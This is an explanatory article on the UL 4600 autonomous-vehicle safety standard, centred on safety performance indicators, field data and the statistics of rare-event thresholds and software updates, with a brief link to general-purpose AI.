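# Safety performance indicators and field feedback in UL 4600, and their use for general-purpose AI

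## UL 4600, safety cases and why they need field data

UL 4600 is an American consensus standard for judging whether the safety case for a self-driving vehicle or similar autonomous product is adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The manufacturer writes most of it before the vehicle enters service, so it rests on assumptions about the world, such as how often it snows in the city of operation, what pedestrians look like, and whether the traffic lights have power. Testing can check many of these assumptions but not all of them, because public roads are open to anyone and keep changing. UL 4600 therefore requires manufacturers to keep measuring after release and to link what they measure to specific claims in the safety case.

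Safety cases are much older than self-driving cars. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, traces them to a series of serious accidents, including the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. These industries already had safety standards, mostly prescriptive codes, and an operator could call a plant safe because it met the regulator's rules. The industries lacked a systematic examination of what could go wrong and a way to communicate it to the regulator. A safety case makes the operator responsible for that work and for explaining why the system is safe. This suits a new technology, for which nobody yet knows the right rules.

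### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that must be true for the safety case to hold. The argument gives the reasons for believing the claim, and the evidence (test results, analyses, simulations) supports the argument. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety firm Edge Case Research, phrase these as three questions: what does "safe" mean, why do we think the vehicle is safe, and where is the data?

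Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a small example. In Koopman (2021), *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, the claim is that the system avoids pedestrians, and the argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres accordingly. Three sub-claims carry the argument: the vehicle detects pedestrians, it steers around those it has detected, and it stops if it cannot steer around them. Each needs evidence of its own. The first of them divides again:

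- Claim: the vehicle detects pedestrians well enough for steering and braking to avoid them.
  - Sub-claim: it overlooks very few people who are there. Evidence: the false-negative rate, the share of real pedestrians that the sensors and software miss in tests.
  - Sub-claim: it seldom reports people who are not there, and so seldom brakes hard for nothing. Evidence: the false-positive rate, a measure of how often "ghost" pedestrians appear.

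These two rates are also the minimum evidence that the standard's 2019 voting draft requires for a claim of adequate perception, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). Manufacturers may add other metrics.

A full safety case is a large tree of this kind, with one top claim at the root and evidence at the leaves. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, list the ways gaps get into it. The evidence under a leaf may be weak, the division of a claim into sub-claims may leave something out, or an assumption from the design phase may stop holding in operation. The pedestrian claim could have all three problems. The manufacturer may have measured the false-negative rate on too few night-time images. Neither sub-claim covers whether the software correctly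 judges which way a person is walking. And the manufacturer may have measured both rates in a dry city, then opened a service in one where people carry umbrellas half the year.

More testing helps with the first kind of gap, up to a point. Koopman thinks a developer can reach the first few "nines" of reliability by brute force, but not all of them. If a dangerous situation arises on average once in 100 million km, the chance of never meeting it in 10 million km of test driving is about nine in ten. A test programme of any length also can't reveal a change that comes after it ends.

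### How the standard came about

Work on the standard began after an Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the first recorded traffic death involving a self-driving vehicle. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that Mike Wagner, the head of Edge Case Research, spoke a month later at an event held by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit standards body, and then began discussing a standard with UL's Deborah Prince. Koopman, who also worked at Edge Case Research, became the standard's main technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts from vehicle developers, insurers, universities, a consumer group and the US Department of Transportation approved the text after hundreds of comments, and UL published the first edition on 1 April 2020.

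The second edition, published on 15 March 2022, revised the requirements for safety cases, risk assessment, sensors and object tracking. By then a group was working on a separate standard for trucks. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* (2022), the panel decided that automated trucks did not differ enough from cars to need one, and merged the two efforts. The third edition, published on 17 March 2023, added trucking to the scope, largely through truck-specific examples. It appears to be the current edition, since the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent in mid-2026.

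### Clauses, prompt elements and the operational design domain

At the launch of UL 4600, Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "We're standardizing the safety case", as opposed to the product. A company may use whatever sensors and software it likes, but it has much less freedom in how it explains why the result is safe.

Chapters 5 to 17, the core of the standard, set out what the safety case must contain. Each numbered clause states a requirement, with "prompt elements" under it that give more detailed points for the safety case to address. Each prompt is graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfall (a warning against a known mistake). Ratiu and colleagues give two examples. A prompt in the chapter on the product's lifecycle requires the manufacturer to consider, whenever it updates the software, whether its safety indicators need updating too. Another, in the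 chapter on safety cases, highly recommends metrics for evaluating the company's safety culture.

Other prompts are far more concrete, such as lightning striking a moving car or black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. They work as a memory aid. The first edition ran to 281 pages, and Koopman answered complaints about its length by saying that a company has to deal only with the points that matter for its vehicle. UL does not claim that the lists are complete. In the scope text of the third edition, UL (2023) describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add hazards of their own.

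Manufacturers can also rule out a hazard by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. They must then argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. In UL's own example, a company excludes snow from the ODD, but unforecast snow can still fall during a trip. In its safety case, the company then has to argue that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane, and that snow is so rare in the town where it operates that an occasional stationary car is an acceptable risk. In another example, the company uses maps and geofences to exclude unpaved roads. Roads under repair temporarily lose their lane markings, so the argument also has to cover how quickly the company finds out about roadworks.

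One argument depends on snow being rare in a particular place, and the other on news of roadworks there reaching the map in time. The manufacturer can estimate both before launch, but it learns whether the estimates were right by operating there, and a correct estimate can go out of date.

Something also has to enforce the ODD. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that older safety engineering could leave this to a human operator, such as a pilot who declines to fly in extreme weather. A driverless vehicle has to recognise the limits of its ODD itself and do something acceptably safe when events push it outside them without warning.

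### What the standard leaves open

UL 4600 defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk, as UL (2020) stated when announcing the first edition. The current scope text leaves others to decide how much risk society should accept and to settle questions of liability and ethics. It also excludes whether a human supervisor or remote driver can do the job safely.

The definitions have the same gap. As Koopman and Widen summarise them, "safe" means having an acceptable remaining risk as the safety case defines it, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk that the safety case has determined. Both definitions depend on a document the manufacturer writes. If a company conforms to UL 4600, an outsider can infer that it has built an orderly argument and covered the required topics, but not how many deaths per billion kilometres it has decided to tolerate.

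UL 4600 does not require a company to show its safety case to the public or to any third party, so outsiders may learn nothing about it. The standard requires an independent assessor, but Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) confirms that the assessor can come from inside the company. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside assessor. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team make the substantive technical assessment. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that once the assessor has signed off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The assessment report covers the degree of conformance to the standard but does not give the contents of the safety case.

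Companies can also use the standard as guidance without ever seeking an assessment. UL Standards & Engagement says the robotaxi company Waymo and the truck developer Aurora refer to UL 4600 in their published safety documents, but referring to the standard does not mean they conform to it.

UL 4600 allows this latitude because in 2020 the industry had not settled on a technology or a testing regime, and there was little evidence to support a numerical pass mark. But the latitude has a serious drawback. If a company sets its own level of acceptable risk and its own employee may check the paperwork, a well-organised argument with a false premise can pass review, although data from the road can still expose the premise.

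### Arguments that failed on the road

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had prepared its vehicles to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars also froze and blocked traffic. The problem was with the confirmations. In a passage quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo explains that the outage caused a concentrated spike in requests, which led to a backlog and late responses.

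In safety case terms, the claim about one car at one dark signal held up thousands of times. The underlying assumption that only a few cars would need help at once, whether or not anyone had written it down, was wrong. A safety argument can have such a gap even when the hazard is already known, as it was here. UL's scope text mentions failed traffic signals in an example, and Koopman and Widen had asked the year before what a power outage at traffic signals would do to a robotaxi fleet. They were thinking of an earlier mass stranding, which reports attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network, although the cars got stuck on a different street.

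Koopman and Widen collect other cases. One robotaxi followed a long articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. Another struck a pedestrian whom a different car had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over with the person underneath. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 occasions on which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Many such cases involve no crash. The vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle and stops, as intended under the last sub-claim in Koopman's pedestrian example, but in doing so it blocks a fire engine.

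These anecdotes show that arguments good enough to put vehicles on the road had gaps that were found only in operation. They cannot show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, because they come without a count of the kilometres driven, and Koopman and Widen grant that people make all the same kinds of mistake.

Traditional practice handles safety problems discovered after deployment badly. Car makers presume a vehicle is safe once it enters series production, and treat a later defect as a fault in development or manufacturing that may call for a recall. Engineers describe safety cases as "living documents", but Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* that engineers treat the safety case for a conventional system as nearly static, valid for the system and evidence that existed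 on the day it was submitted.

UL 4600 requires a safety case to include safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measured quantities with thresholds that bear on named claims. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) explains that there is always a chance that the people who wrote a safety case forgot something, or assumed something less true than they thought, and that SPIs exist so that they find out and can repair the argument.

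Developers of general-purpose AI have a similar problem. General-purpose AI is a model or system, such as a large language model, that can be used for many tasks its developer did not list in advance, so it lacks the bounded set of operating conditions that an ODD gives a vehicle. For both vehicles and general-purpose AI, the developer has to argue for safety before release, with whatever evidence exists by then, and needs a way to keep that argument true afterwards.

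## What counts as a safety performance indicator

The 2023 edition of UL 4600, as quoted by Ratiu and colleagues, defines an SPI as a metric, "supported by evidence", which "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". A metric without a threshold, or without a claim that depends on it, is not an SPI, even if it seems relevant to safety.

### From "related to safety" to a threshold and a claim

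The first edition, from 2020, described SPIs more loosely, as performance metrics specifically related to safety. This was intentionally broad, covering both the number of pedestrians a single sensor failed to detect and the number of collisions on the road. Fratrik and Nneji, presenting the standard to a mining safety group that October, explained SPIs through three questions: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. Neither the description nor the questions gave engineers a clear limit on what counted as an SPI. Koopman noticed a tendency to call metrics SPIs when they had little to do with safety.

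Koopman made the idea of an SPI more precise in steps. In December 2020, he wrote in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* that an SPI should trace directly to parts of the safety case. Slides he presented in February 2021 describe SPIs as monitoring the validity of claims. In June 2021, after long discussions with Aaron Kane, he added a threshold in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. A threshold turns a measurement into a yes or a no, which fits directly into an argument made of claims.

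It is less clear when the new wording entered the standard. Koopman's summary of the second edition, *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*, describes a substantially rewritten terminology section but does not mention SPIs, and UL's list of changes for that edition does not mention chapter 16, which covers metrics. The standard may still use the older phrase alongside the newer one, since *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) attributes both to UL 4600. The committee is still working on the text, and a meeting notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists revision proposals on the agenda for April 2026, including an annex with an example safety case.

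### The parts of the definition

A *metric* can describe how the product performs, how good the design or development process is, or how well staff follow operating procedures. Most are rates, such as incidents per million km or maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. Others describe one version of the software, such as significant defects per thousand lines of code. Ratiu and colleagues report that a note in the standard requires companies to link SPI data to the configuration that produced them. Without that link, a fleet's miss rate could combine data from different software versions.

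*Supported by evidence* means that the values come from measurement. An engineer can calculate a brake computer's expected failure rate from its parts list and cite it in the safety case, but only a count of real failures can be used for an SPI.

The *threshold comparison* produces "true" or "false", and Koopman and Kane call the false state an SPI violation. The comparison can be as complicated as the engineers like. For example, it could test whether a vehicle's speed, position and distance to other traffic together lie inside a region calculated to be safe. The definition does not mention exposure, the amount of use over which events are counted, but most thresholds need it, because "no more than one collision" means little without a number of kilometres. Denney and Pai (2024), who work on aircraft at NASA's Ames Research Center, include exposure explicitly in *Reconciling Safety Measurement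 and Dynamic Assurance*. Their indicators consist of a metric and a threshold over a specified length of time or number of operations.

To *condition a claim* is to make its standing in the argument depend on the comparison. In a 2022 paper quoted in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering* (Chambers, 2025), Johansson and Koopman write that all the arithmetic stays inside the comparison, which outputs a logic value related to the truth of the claim.

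Chambers, a systems engineer with five decades in the field, doubts that this can work for a car that learned to drive from video. He argues that nobody has written discrete requirements for such a car, so there are none to test. His argument seems right for claims about how the software works internally, but weaker for claims about what the vehicle does. A company can claim that its cars overlook at most one pedestrian in a thousand, and measure whether this is true, without specifying how a neural network recognises people. Somebody still has to decide which pedestrians count towards the thousand, at what distance and in what light, because the training video doesn't determine that.

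### A worked example

Herd and Heinemann built an SPI for software that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. The claim concerns the detector's performance, and the pre-release evidence is a test in which it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a hit rate of 95.66%. During operation, a program divides the number of missed cones in each video frame by the number present within a set distance, and records a violation if the ratio exceeds the threshold. All of this happens in a simulator, which provides the true position of every cone, information that a car on a real road doesn't have.

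*Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* suggests a substitute that works in cars that have three types of sensor and act on the majority reading. When two sensors report an object and the third does not, the car stays safe and can log a probable miss by the third. The example below uses invented numbers to apply this to the pedestrian claim from the previous section.

- **Claim:** within the operational design domain, the camera misses no more than 1% of pedestrians at a distance of 40 m.
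- **Metric:** of the pedestrians whom both the radar and the lidar (a laser scanner) report at 40 m, the share whom the camera does not report.
- **Data source:** the log of the voting software, which every car uploads daily together with its software version.
- **Threshold:** 1%, over the latest 100,000 such pedestrians across the fleet.
- **Reason for the threshold:** a higher claim in the safety case says that the three sensors together overlook no more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 at that distance, and the camera has to be good enough for that claim to hold.

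The last line requires some arithmetic. Suppose each sensor misses a share *p* of pedestrians, and the sensors' misses are independent. The vote fails when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, which happens with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.01 this is 0.000298, or about 1 pedestrian in 3,400, which is less than a third of the allowed 1 in 1,000. The rest of the allowance is a reserve for pedestrians who are hard for several sensors to detect at once. Without that reserve, each sensor could miss about 1.8% of pedestrians.

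A vehicle whose higher claim allowed only 1 overlooked pedestrian in 10,000 would need a stricter limit. Each sensor could miss at most about 0.6%, and the same camera would not meet that limit. Koopman and Kane ask whether 1% false negatives on one camera is good enough and answer, "Well, it depends". In the formula, it depends on the other sensors, how independent they are, and how many misses the higher claim allows.

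### What a violation proves, and what silence does not

Suppose the fleet's logs show that the camera missed 1.2% of pedestrians. Unless chance or faulty logging explains this, the claim about the camera is false, and the company has to change something.

Now suppose the logged miss rate is 0.6%. The claim has passed this test, but it could still be false, because the metric omits the pedestrians in most danger, those whom both the camera and the lidar miss. Even if the radar detects one of them, the software rejects the detection as false because neither of the other sensors confirms it. If the camera and the lidar both tend to miss people in dark coats on wet nights, the camera's true miss rate can be well above 1% while the logged rate stays at 0.6%.

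The same applies to SPIs in general. If an SPI is false, its claim is false, but if the SPI is true, the claim may be true or false. Ratiu and colleagues say that an SPI under-approximates the ways its claim can fail. They add that a full safety case has too many claims for engineers to give each one an SPI, so some claims will fail with nothing measuring them. More indicators help with particular gaps. For example, Koopman lists an SPI that tracks how often several sensors fail together, which is the weakness in the camera example, though measuring this needs a source of truth outside the vote.

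Koopman and Kane say that a satisfied SPI supports its claim, but they don't say by how much. Herd and Heinemann point out that in an argument without numbers, an SPI can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged, so a year without violations has no effect. To make such a year count as evidence, they give every claim three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* successes and *s* failures, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and uncertainty is the remaining 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). For the cone test, these are 0.9558, 0.0434 and 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann then raised the uncertainty by hand, because a large test set can still be a poor one.

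In operation, evidence without violations raises confidence in the claim, while a single violation immediately turns belief into disbelief. This penalty is deliberately harsher than ordinary Bayesian updating, in which one failure among thousands of successes would barely matter. This seems a sensible way to credit good performance, and Koopman and Kane allow outputs other than true and false if the safety case can use them. But on a real road, confidence in the camera would rise every week without a logged violation, even if the camera was missing people who therefore never appeared in the log. This problem doesn't arise in the simulator, where the true positions are known.

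A claim can also be false while the car is still safe. At 1.2%, the formula gives 1 overlooked pedestrian in about 2,300, so the claim about all three sensors still holds. Ratiu and colleagues expect violations low in the safety case to be more common and less serious, because margins and backup mechanisms stop a weak component from causing a loss. A violation of the top claim is more serious because it means the whole argument has failed.

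Denney and Pai see a danger in these harmless violations. A company relaxes a limit to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and the lack of accidents starts to look like proof that the limit was too strict. After a few rounds of this, the vehicle operates at a higher risk than anyone approved. Safety researchers call this process practical drift. Denney and Pai criticise indicators attached only to arguments because they show which claim has failed but not how much the risk has changed. They propose tying indicators to a risk model as well. The voting formula is a very small model of that kind. It converts a camera reading of 1.2% into a risk for the whole system, provided the sensors fail independently.

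### KPIs, safety monitors and aviation

Any performance metric that does not meet the definition is a key performance indicator (KPI). Companies use KPIs, such as fuel economy, to track progress and quality. Whether a metric is a KPI or part of an SPI depends more on how a company uses it than on what it measures. A camera's miss rate is a KPI when an engineer uses it to check whether this month's software is better than last month's, and it becomes part of an SPI once the safety case sets a limit on it.

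An SPI also differs from a safety monitor, the on-board function that watches one vehicle and may stop it when something goes wrong. Some SPI violations may also trigger a stop, but Koopman and Kane point out that a single vehicle cannot usefully respond to many of them. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km, and a car has one. Only the records of the whole fleet can show whether that incident falls within the allowed rate or is one of too many.

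Monitors supply useful data for SPIs. A safety case often relies on a fail-safe, such as pulling over when a sensor fails. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* recommends measuring how often the fail-safe activates and how often it works. If engineers assumed in the safety case that it works 99% of the time, but it actually works 90% of the time, it fails ten times as often as they assumed.

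The term originated in aviation and has a long history there. Aviation SPIs cover the operation of aircraft and the work of a safety management system, the routine an organisation uses to track hazards and check its own performance. Denney and Pai give an example for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. The maximum acceptable probability of running off the side is one in a million per taxi operation, so the indicator's limit is one such event in a million taxi operations. This indicator would also be an SPI under UL 4600 if it were attached to a claim in a safety case. Koopman and Kane call their definition a superset of the aviation usage because it also includes technical metrics and metrics from the design stage.

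### Borderline cases

Passengers dislike a car that lurches through corners, so a company will want to measure ride smoothness. Koopman and Kane class it as a KPI rather than a safety performance indicator. They concede that a rough ride might be correlated with crashes, since sloppy control could cause both, but a safety performance indicator has to measure whether a claim in the safety case holds. A company that believed in the connection could claim in its safety case that the car stays within 20 cm of its planned path, and measure that.

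A crash total is an obvious safety metric, but a bare count does not meet the definition of a safety performance indicator (SPI). "Twelve crashes last year" includes no measure of exposure, no limit and no claim that would be false if the number were thirteen. Koopman and Kane hold that everything related to safety belongs in the safety case, so whatever is missing from it is by definition unrelated to safety. Taken literally, this would let a company make its crashes irrelevant by leaving them out, so a crash total with no claim attached is better read as a sign of a gap in the safety case. Ratiu and colleagues close that gap by requiring enough SPIs to capture every loss, incident and near miss at the level of the whole vehicle.

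A code-review metric can be an SPI if the safety case relies on it, even though it doesn't measure driving. Programmers read one another's code before release to find mistakes, and a company can measure how well this works by dividing the defects they find by all the defects anyone ever finds in that code. The safety case might rely on this figure by claiming, for instance, that reviewers catch at least 80% of serious defects. Koopman and Kane include peer review effectiveness among their examples of metrics. Such an SPI changes slowly. Herd and Heinemann distinguish SPIs that update continuously during operation, those that update after an event such as a major software release, and those that companies re-evaluate only occasionally. The code-review figure also lags because the defects that reviewers missed take months to turn up.

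A *safety-culture metric* is the hardest to fit. Prompt 5.6.1.3, which recommends such metrics, belongs to a clause on the role of safety culture in reducing risk. A company could survey its staff on whether they feel free to report problems and set a threshold of 3.5 out of 5. But a score of 3.4 doesn't falsify the claim that the company has a good safety culture in the way that 1.2% falsifies the claim about the camera, because the threshold is arbitrary and people may answer as they think their manager would like. A narrower claim works better, such as one that the company investigates 95% of reported hazards within 30 days. Even then, a company would score very well if its staff were afraid to report anything. The prompt, as Ratiu and colleagues summarise it, refers to metrics and not to SPIs, so a company can follow the recommendation with a survey that serves only as a KPI.

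### What the clauses require

Clause 16.1.1 requires the safety case to include SPIs, and clauses 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 govern how companies define them. The clauses that follow cover collecting the data and acting on them, which are part of the feedback loop. Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, written under the first edition of the standard, describes what the definitions should cover and sorts SPIs by what they detect.

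Some safety performance indicators measure the behaviour of the whole vehicle, including collisions and injuries as well as near misses and broken traffic rules. UL 4600 does not allow a set of indicators that counts only harm already done.

Many safety performance indicators measure whether protections work as well as engineers assumed. Suppose the engineers expected to lose one network packet in a million to detectable corruption, but cars in service lose one in ten. The error checks are catching those packets, but at that rate some corrupted data is probably getting past them. Redundancy can also hide a fault. Koopman imagines a car with two computers, either of which can drive it. One crashes every ten minutes, rather than once a year as assumed in the safety case, and nobody notices because the other always takes over. That is about 50,000 times as many crashes as planned. If the two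 fail independently and restart equally fast, both are also down at once about 50,000 times as often.

Other SPIs count surprises, such as objects that the software classifies with low confidence or keeps switching between two classes. A rise in these counts may mean that something new has appeared on the roads since the engineers trained the system, even while object tracking keeps the car safe. Koopman's remaining type covers recoveries from faults, including the fail-safe measurements described above.

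SPIs also appear in other chapters. Prompt 5.4.3.2 requires them to support evidence about aspects of the vehicle that are difficult to reproduce. A timing fault that appears once in several months is a plausible example. Engineers cannot reproduce it on demand, so a record of how often it occurs in service may be the best evidence available.

UL 4600 does not set acceptable levels of risk, and it also leaves the thresholds to the manufacturer. A manufacturer could give the camera a threshold of 5%, and the indicator would still meet the definition because it would be a metric with evidence, a threshold and a claim. But if all three sensors missed 5% of pedestrians, the vote would miss about 1 pedestrian in 140, and an assessor would have to notice that the reason for the threshold no longer held.

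## When field data falsifies a claim: thresholds and rare events

In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. Suppose a fleet has its first such incident after 50 million km. The measured rate is now twice the budget, but the true rate may still be within it, because rare events do not happen at regular intervals. To judge whether the claim is false or the fleet was unlucky, the company needs to know how often a fleet that meets the budget would have an incident this early.

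The usual model for incident counts is the Poisson distribution. If a fleet averages λ incidents over some distance, the probability of exactly *k* incidents is e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!. A fleet that exactly meets the budget averages 0.5 incidents per 50 million km. Over that distance, its chance of at least one incident is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Its chance of at least two is 9%, and of at least three, 1.4%. A company that treated the first incident as a violation would therefore raise a false alarm about four times in ten, compared with about one time in 70 if it waited for the third.

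Waiting for three incidents can also miss a real problem. If the true rate is three times the budget, the fleet averages 1.5 incidents over the same distance and reaches three only 19% of the time. Detection becomes more likely as the fleet drives farther, as the table shows for thresholds that keep the chance of a false alarm between 1% and 2%.

| Distance | Average at the budgeted rate | Threshold | False alarms if the fleet is on budget | Detection if the rate is three times the budget |
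|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million km | 0.5 | 3 incidents | 1.4% | 19% |
| 100 million km | 1 | 4 incidents | 1.9% | 35% |
| 300 million km | 3 | 8 incidents | 1.2% | 68% |
| 500 million km | 5 | 11 incidents | 1.4% | 88% |

By 500 million km, a fleet with three times the budgeted rate has had about 15 incidents, ten more than the safety case allows.

The false-alarm rate, which is the chance that a fleet on budget triggers an alarm, is easily mistaken for the chance that a fleet is on budget after an alarm. Suppose 90% of fleets are on budget and the other 10% have three times the allowed rate. If 1,000 such fleets each drive 50 million km, the 900 on budget produce about 13 alarms and the other 100 about 19, so about 40% of the alarms are false. Of the fleets without an alarm, 92% are on budget, only slightly more than the 90% among all fleets.

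A single incident can still refute other claims. When a robotaxi hit the back half of an articulated bus, that one crash disproved any claim that the robotaxi tracked whole vehicles.

The Poisson model assumes a constant rate and independent incidents. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing environments can break such assumptions. Shared causes can also break them, as when one power failure strands many robotaxis at once. If incidents always came in threes but the overall rate were still one per 100 million km, the chance of reaching three incidents in 50 million km would be 15%, about eleven times the figure in the table.

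### How much driving supports the budget

A company needs about 300 million incident-free km to support, at 95% confidence, the claim that its fleet has at most one incident per 100 million km. If the true rate were exactly one per 100 million km, the fleet would have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million km without an incident, since e^(−3) is about 0.05.

The same formula appears in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise from a system's limitations even when nothing is broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the required distance as −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. The standard's example uses 67% confidence, which would cut the distance for Koopman and Kane's budget to about 110 million km, while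 99% confidence would require 460 million km. ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, so a company can choose one that suits its mileage unless an assessor objects.

A single incident fails this test, and the company may not fix that simply by driving further. A test designed from the start to allow one incident needs 474 million km at 95% confidence. Suppose a company plans for zero incidents in 300 million km, has one, and then extends the test to 474 million km. A fleet whose true incident rate exactly equals the budget would pass either test alone 5% of the time, but it would pass this combined procedure 7.6% of the time.

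Sequential tests allow for such extensions in advance. Betschinske and colleagues examine the oldest of them, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares the likelihood of the data under two candidate rates and stops when the data clearly favor one. It lets testing continue after an incident but hardly shortens the minimum distance. If the chance of passing a bad system is limited to 1%, the test can finish sooner than the zero-incident test only if the company accepts a more than 90% chance that a good system fails.

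Evidence from before the road test can reduce the distance the car must be driven, but the result then depends on a judgement. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the US did in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only beliefs they can defend and the method assumes the least favourable probability distribution that fits those beliefs.

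Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, there is a 90% probability that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% probability that it is only just worse than the claim being tested allows. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles without a death would then raise confidence in the claim to 95%. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the requirement is 476 million miles. They suggest that a simple, separately verified safety system could justify starting at 90%, but someone has to show that it does, because the saving of three quarters of the classical mileage depends on that starting confidence.

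The advantage disappears after a death. With one death on record, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a stricter claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, even with the 90% prior. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts with no preference among rates requires 1.15 billion.

All these calculations assume that failures are counted correctly and in enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analyse an on-board monitor that can fail in two ways, by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. They show that an assessor who has only the total number of failures can make dangerously optimistic claims, even when trying to be conservative. Sorting the failures by type afterwards is difficult because, when a car brakes and no accident follows, someone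 has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

### Many indicators, many looks

A safety case may have hundreds of SPIs. If it has 200, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per month, the company should expect two false alarms a month even if every claim is true. If the indicators are independent, only about 13% of months will have no false alarms.

The company could raise the thresholds so that all 200 indicators together average one false alarm a year, which would require a monthly false-alarm rate of only about 0.04% for each indicator. If the fleet drives 50 million km a month, the threshold for Koopman and Kane's budget would then rise from three incidents to five, and the chance of detecting a tripled incident rate in any one month would fall from 19% to 2%.

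Checking one indicator repeatedly causes the same problem. The three-incident threshold has a 16% chance of at least one false alarm over twelve successive periods of 50 million km. A company can avoid this by setting a single limit for the whole period, such as 11 incidents in 500 million km. It can then check the count every day without raising the chance of a false alarm, because the count never goes down. However, this limit would not trigger an alarm if five incidents happened in the first month.

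Vaccine safety researchers have a better solution, the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains. Each time analysts check the data, they calculate how much better the observed rate fits the data than the expected rate does. For a count *c* and an expected count μ, this score is *c* · ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ) when *c* is above μ, and zero otherwise. With a budget of 0.5 expected incidents, one incident scores 0.2 and three score 2.9. Before surveillance begins, the analysts calculate a critical value from the planned number of checks and the total false-alarm probability they will accept. They raise a signal when the score passes that value.

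*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes how researchers used sequential analysis to compare illness rates after vaccination with background rates each month. A signal in that study led to further sensitivity analyses. Vehicle companies could use the method with little change, but they would have to keep their records stable. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume that data used in an earlier test stay the same. If a company later reclassifies a minor contact as a collision, the earlier tests no longer have the false-alarm rates it planned for.

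### When an update resets the count

Suppose the fleet drives 50 million km a month and gets new software every month. No single version ever accumulates 300 million km, so the company can never support the budget this way if it counts only the current version. If it adds all versions together, it assumes that no update made the car more dangerous, which is one of the things the indicator is meant to check.

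Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new driving an update requires if the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim about human drivers at 95% confidence. The answer depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

- If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles.
- At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles without a death.
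- At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch. The assessor had direct grounds to believe the old version was extremely safe, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. An assessor with equally strong direct evidence about the new version could start again from zero and need fewer miles. Direct evidence about the new version, such as tests of an unchanged safety system, may therefore be more useful than a long record with the old one.

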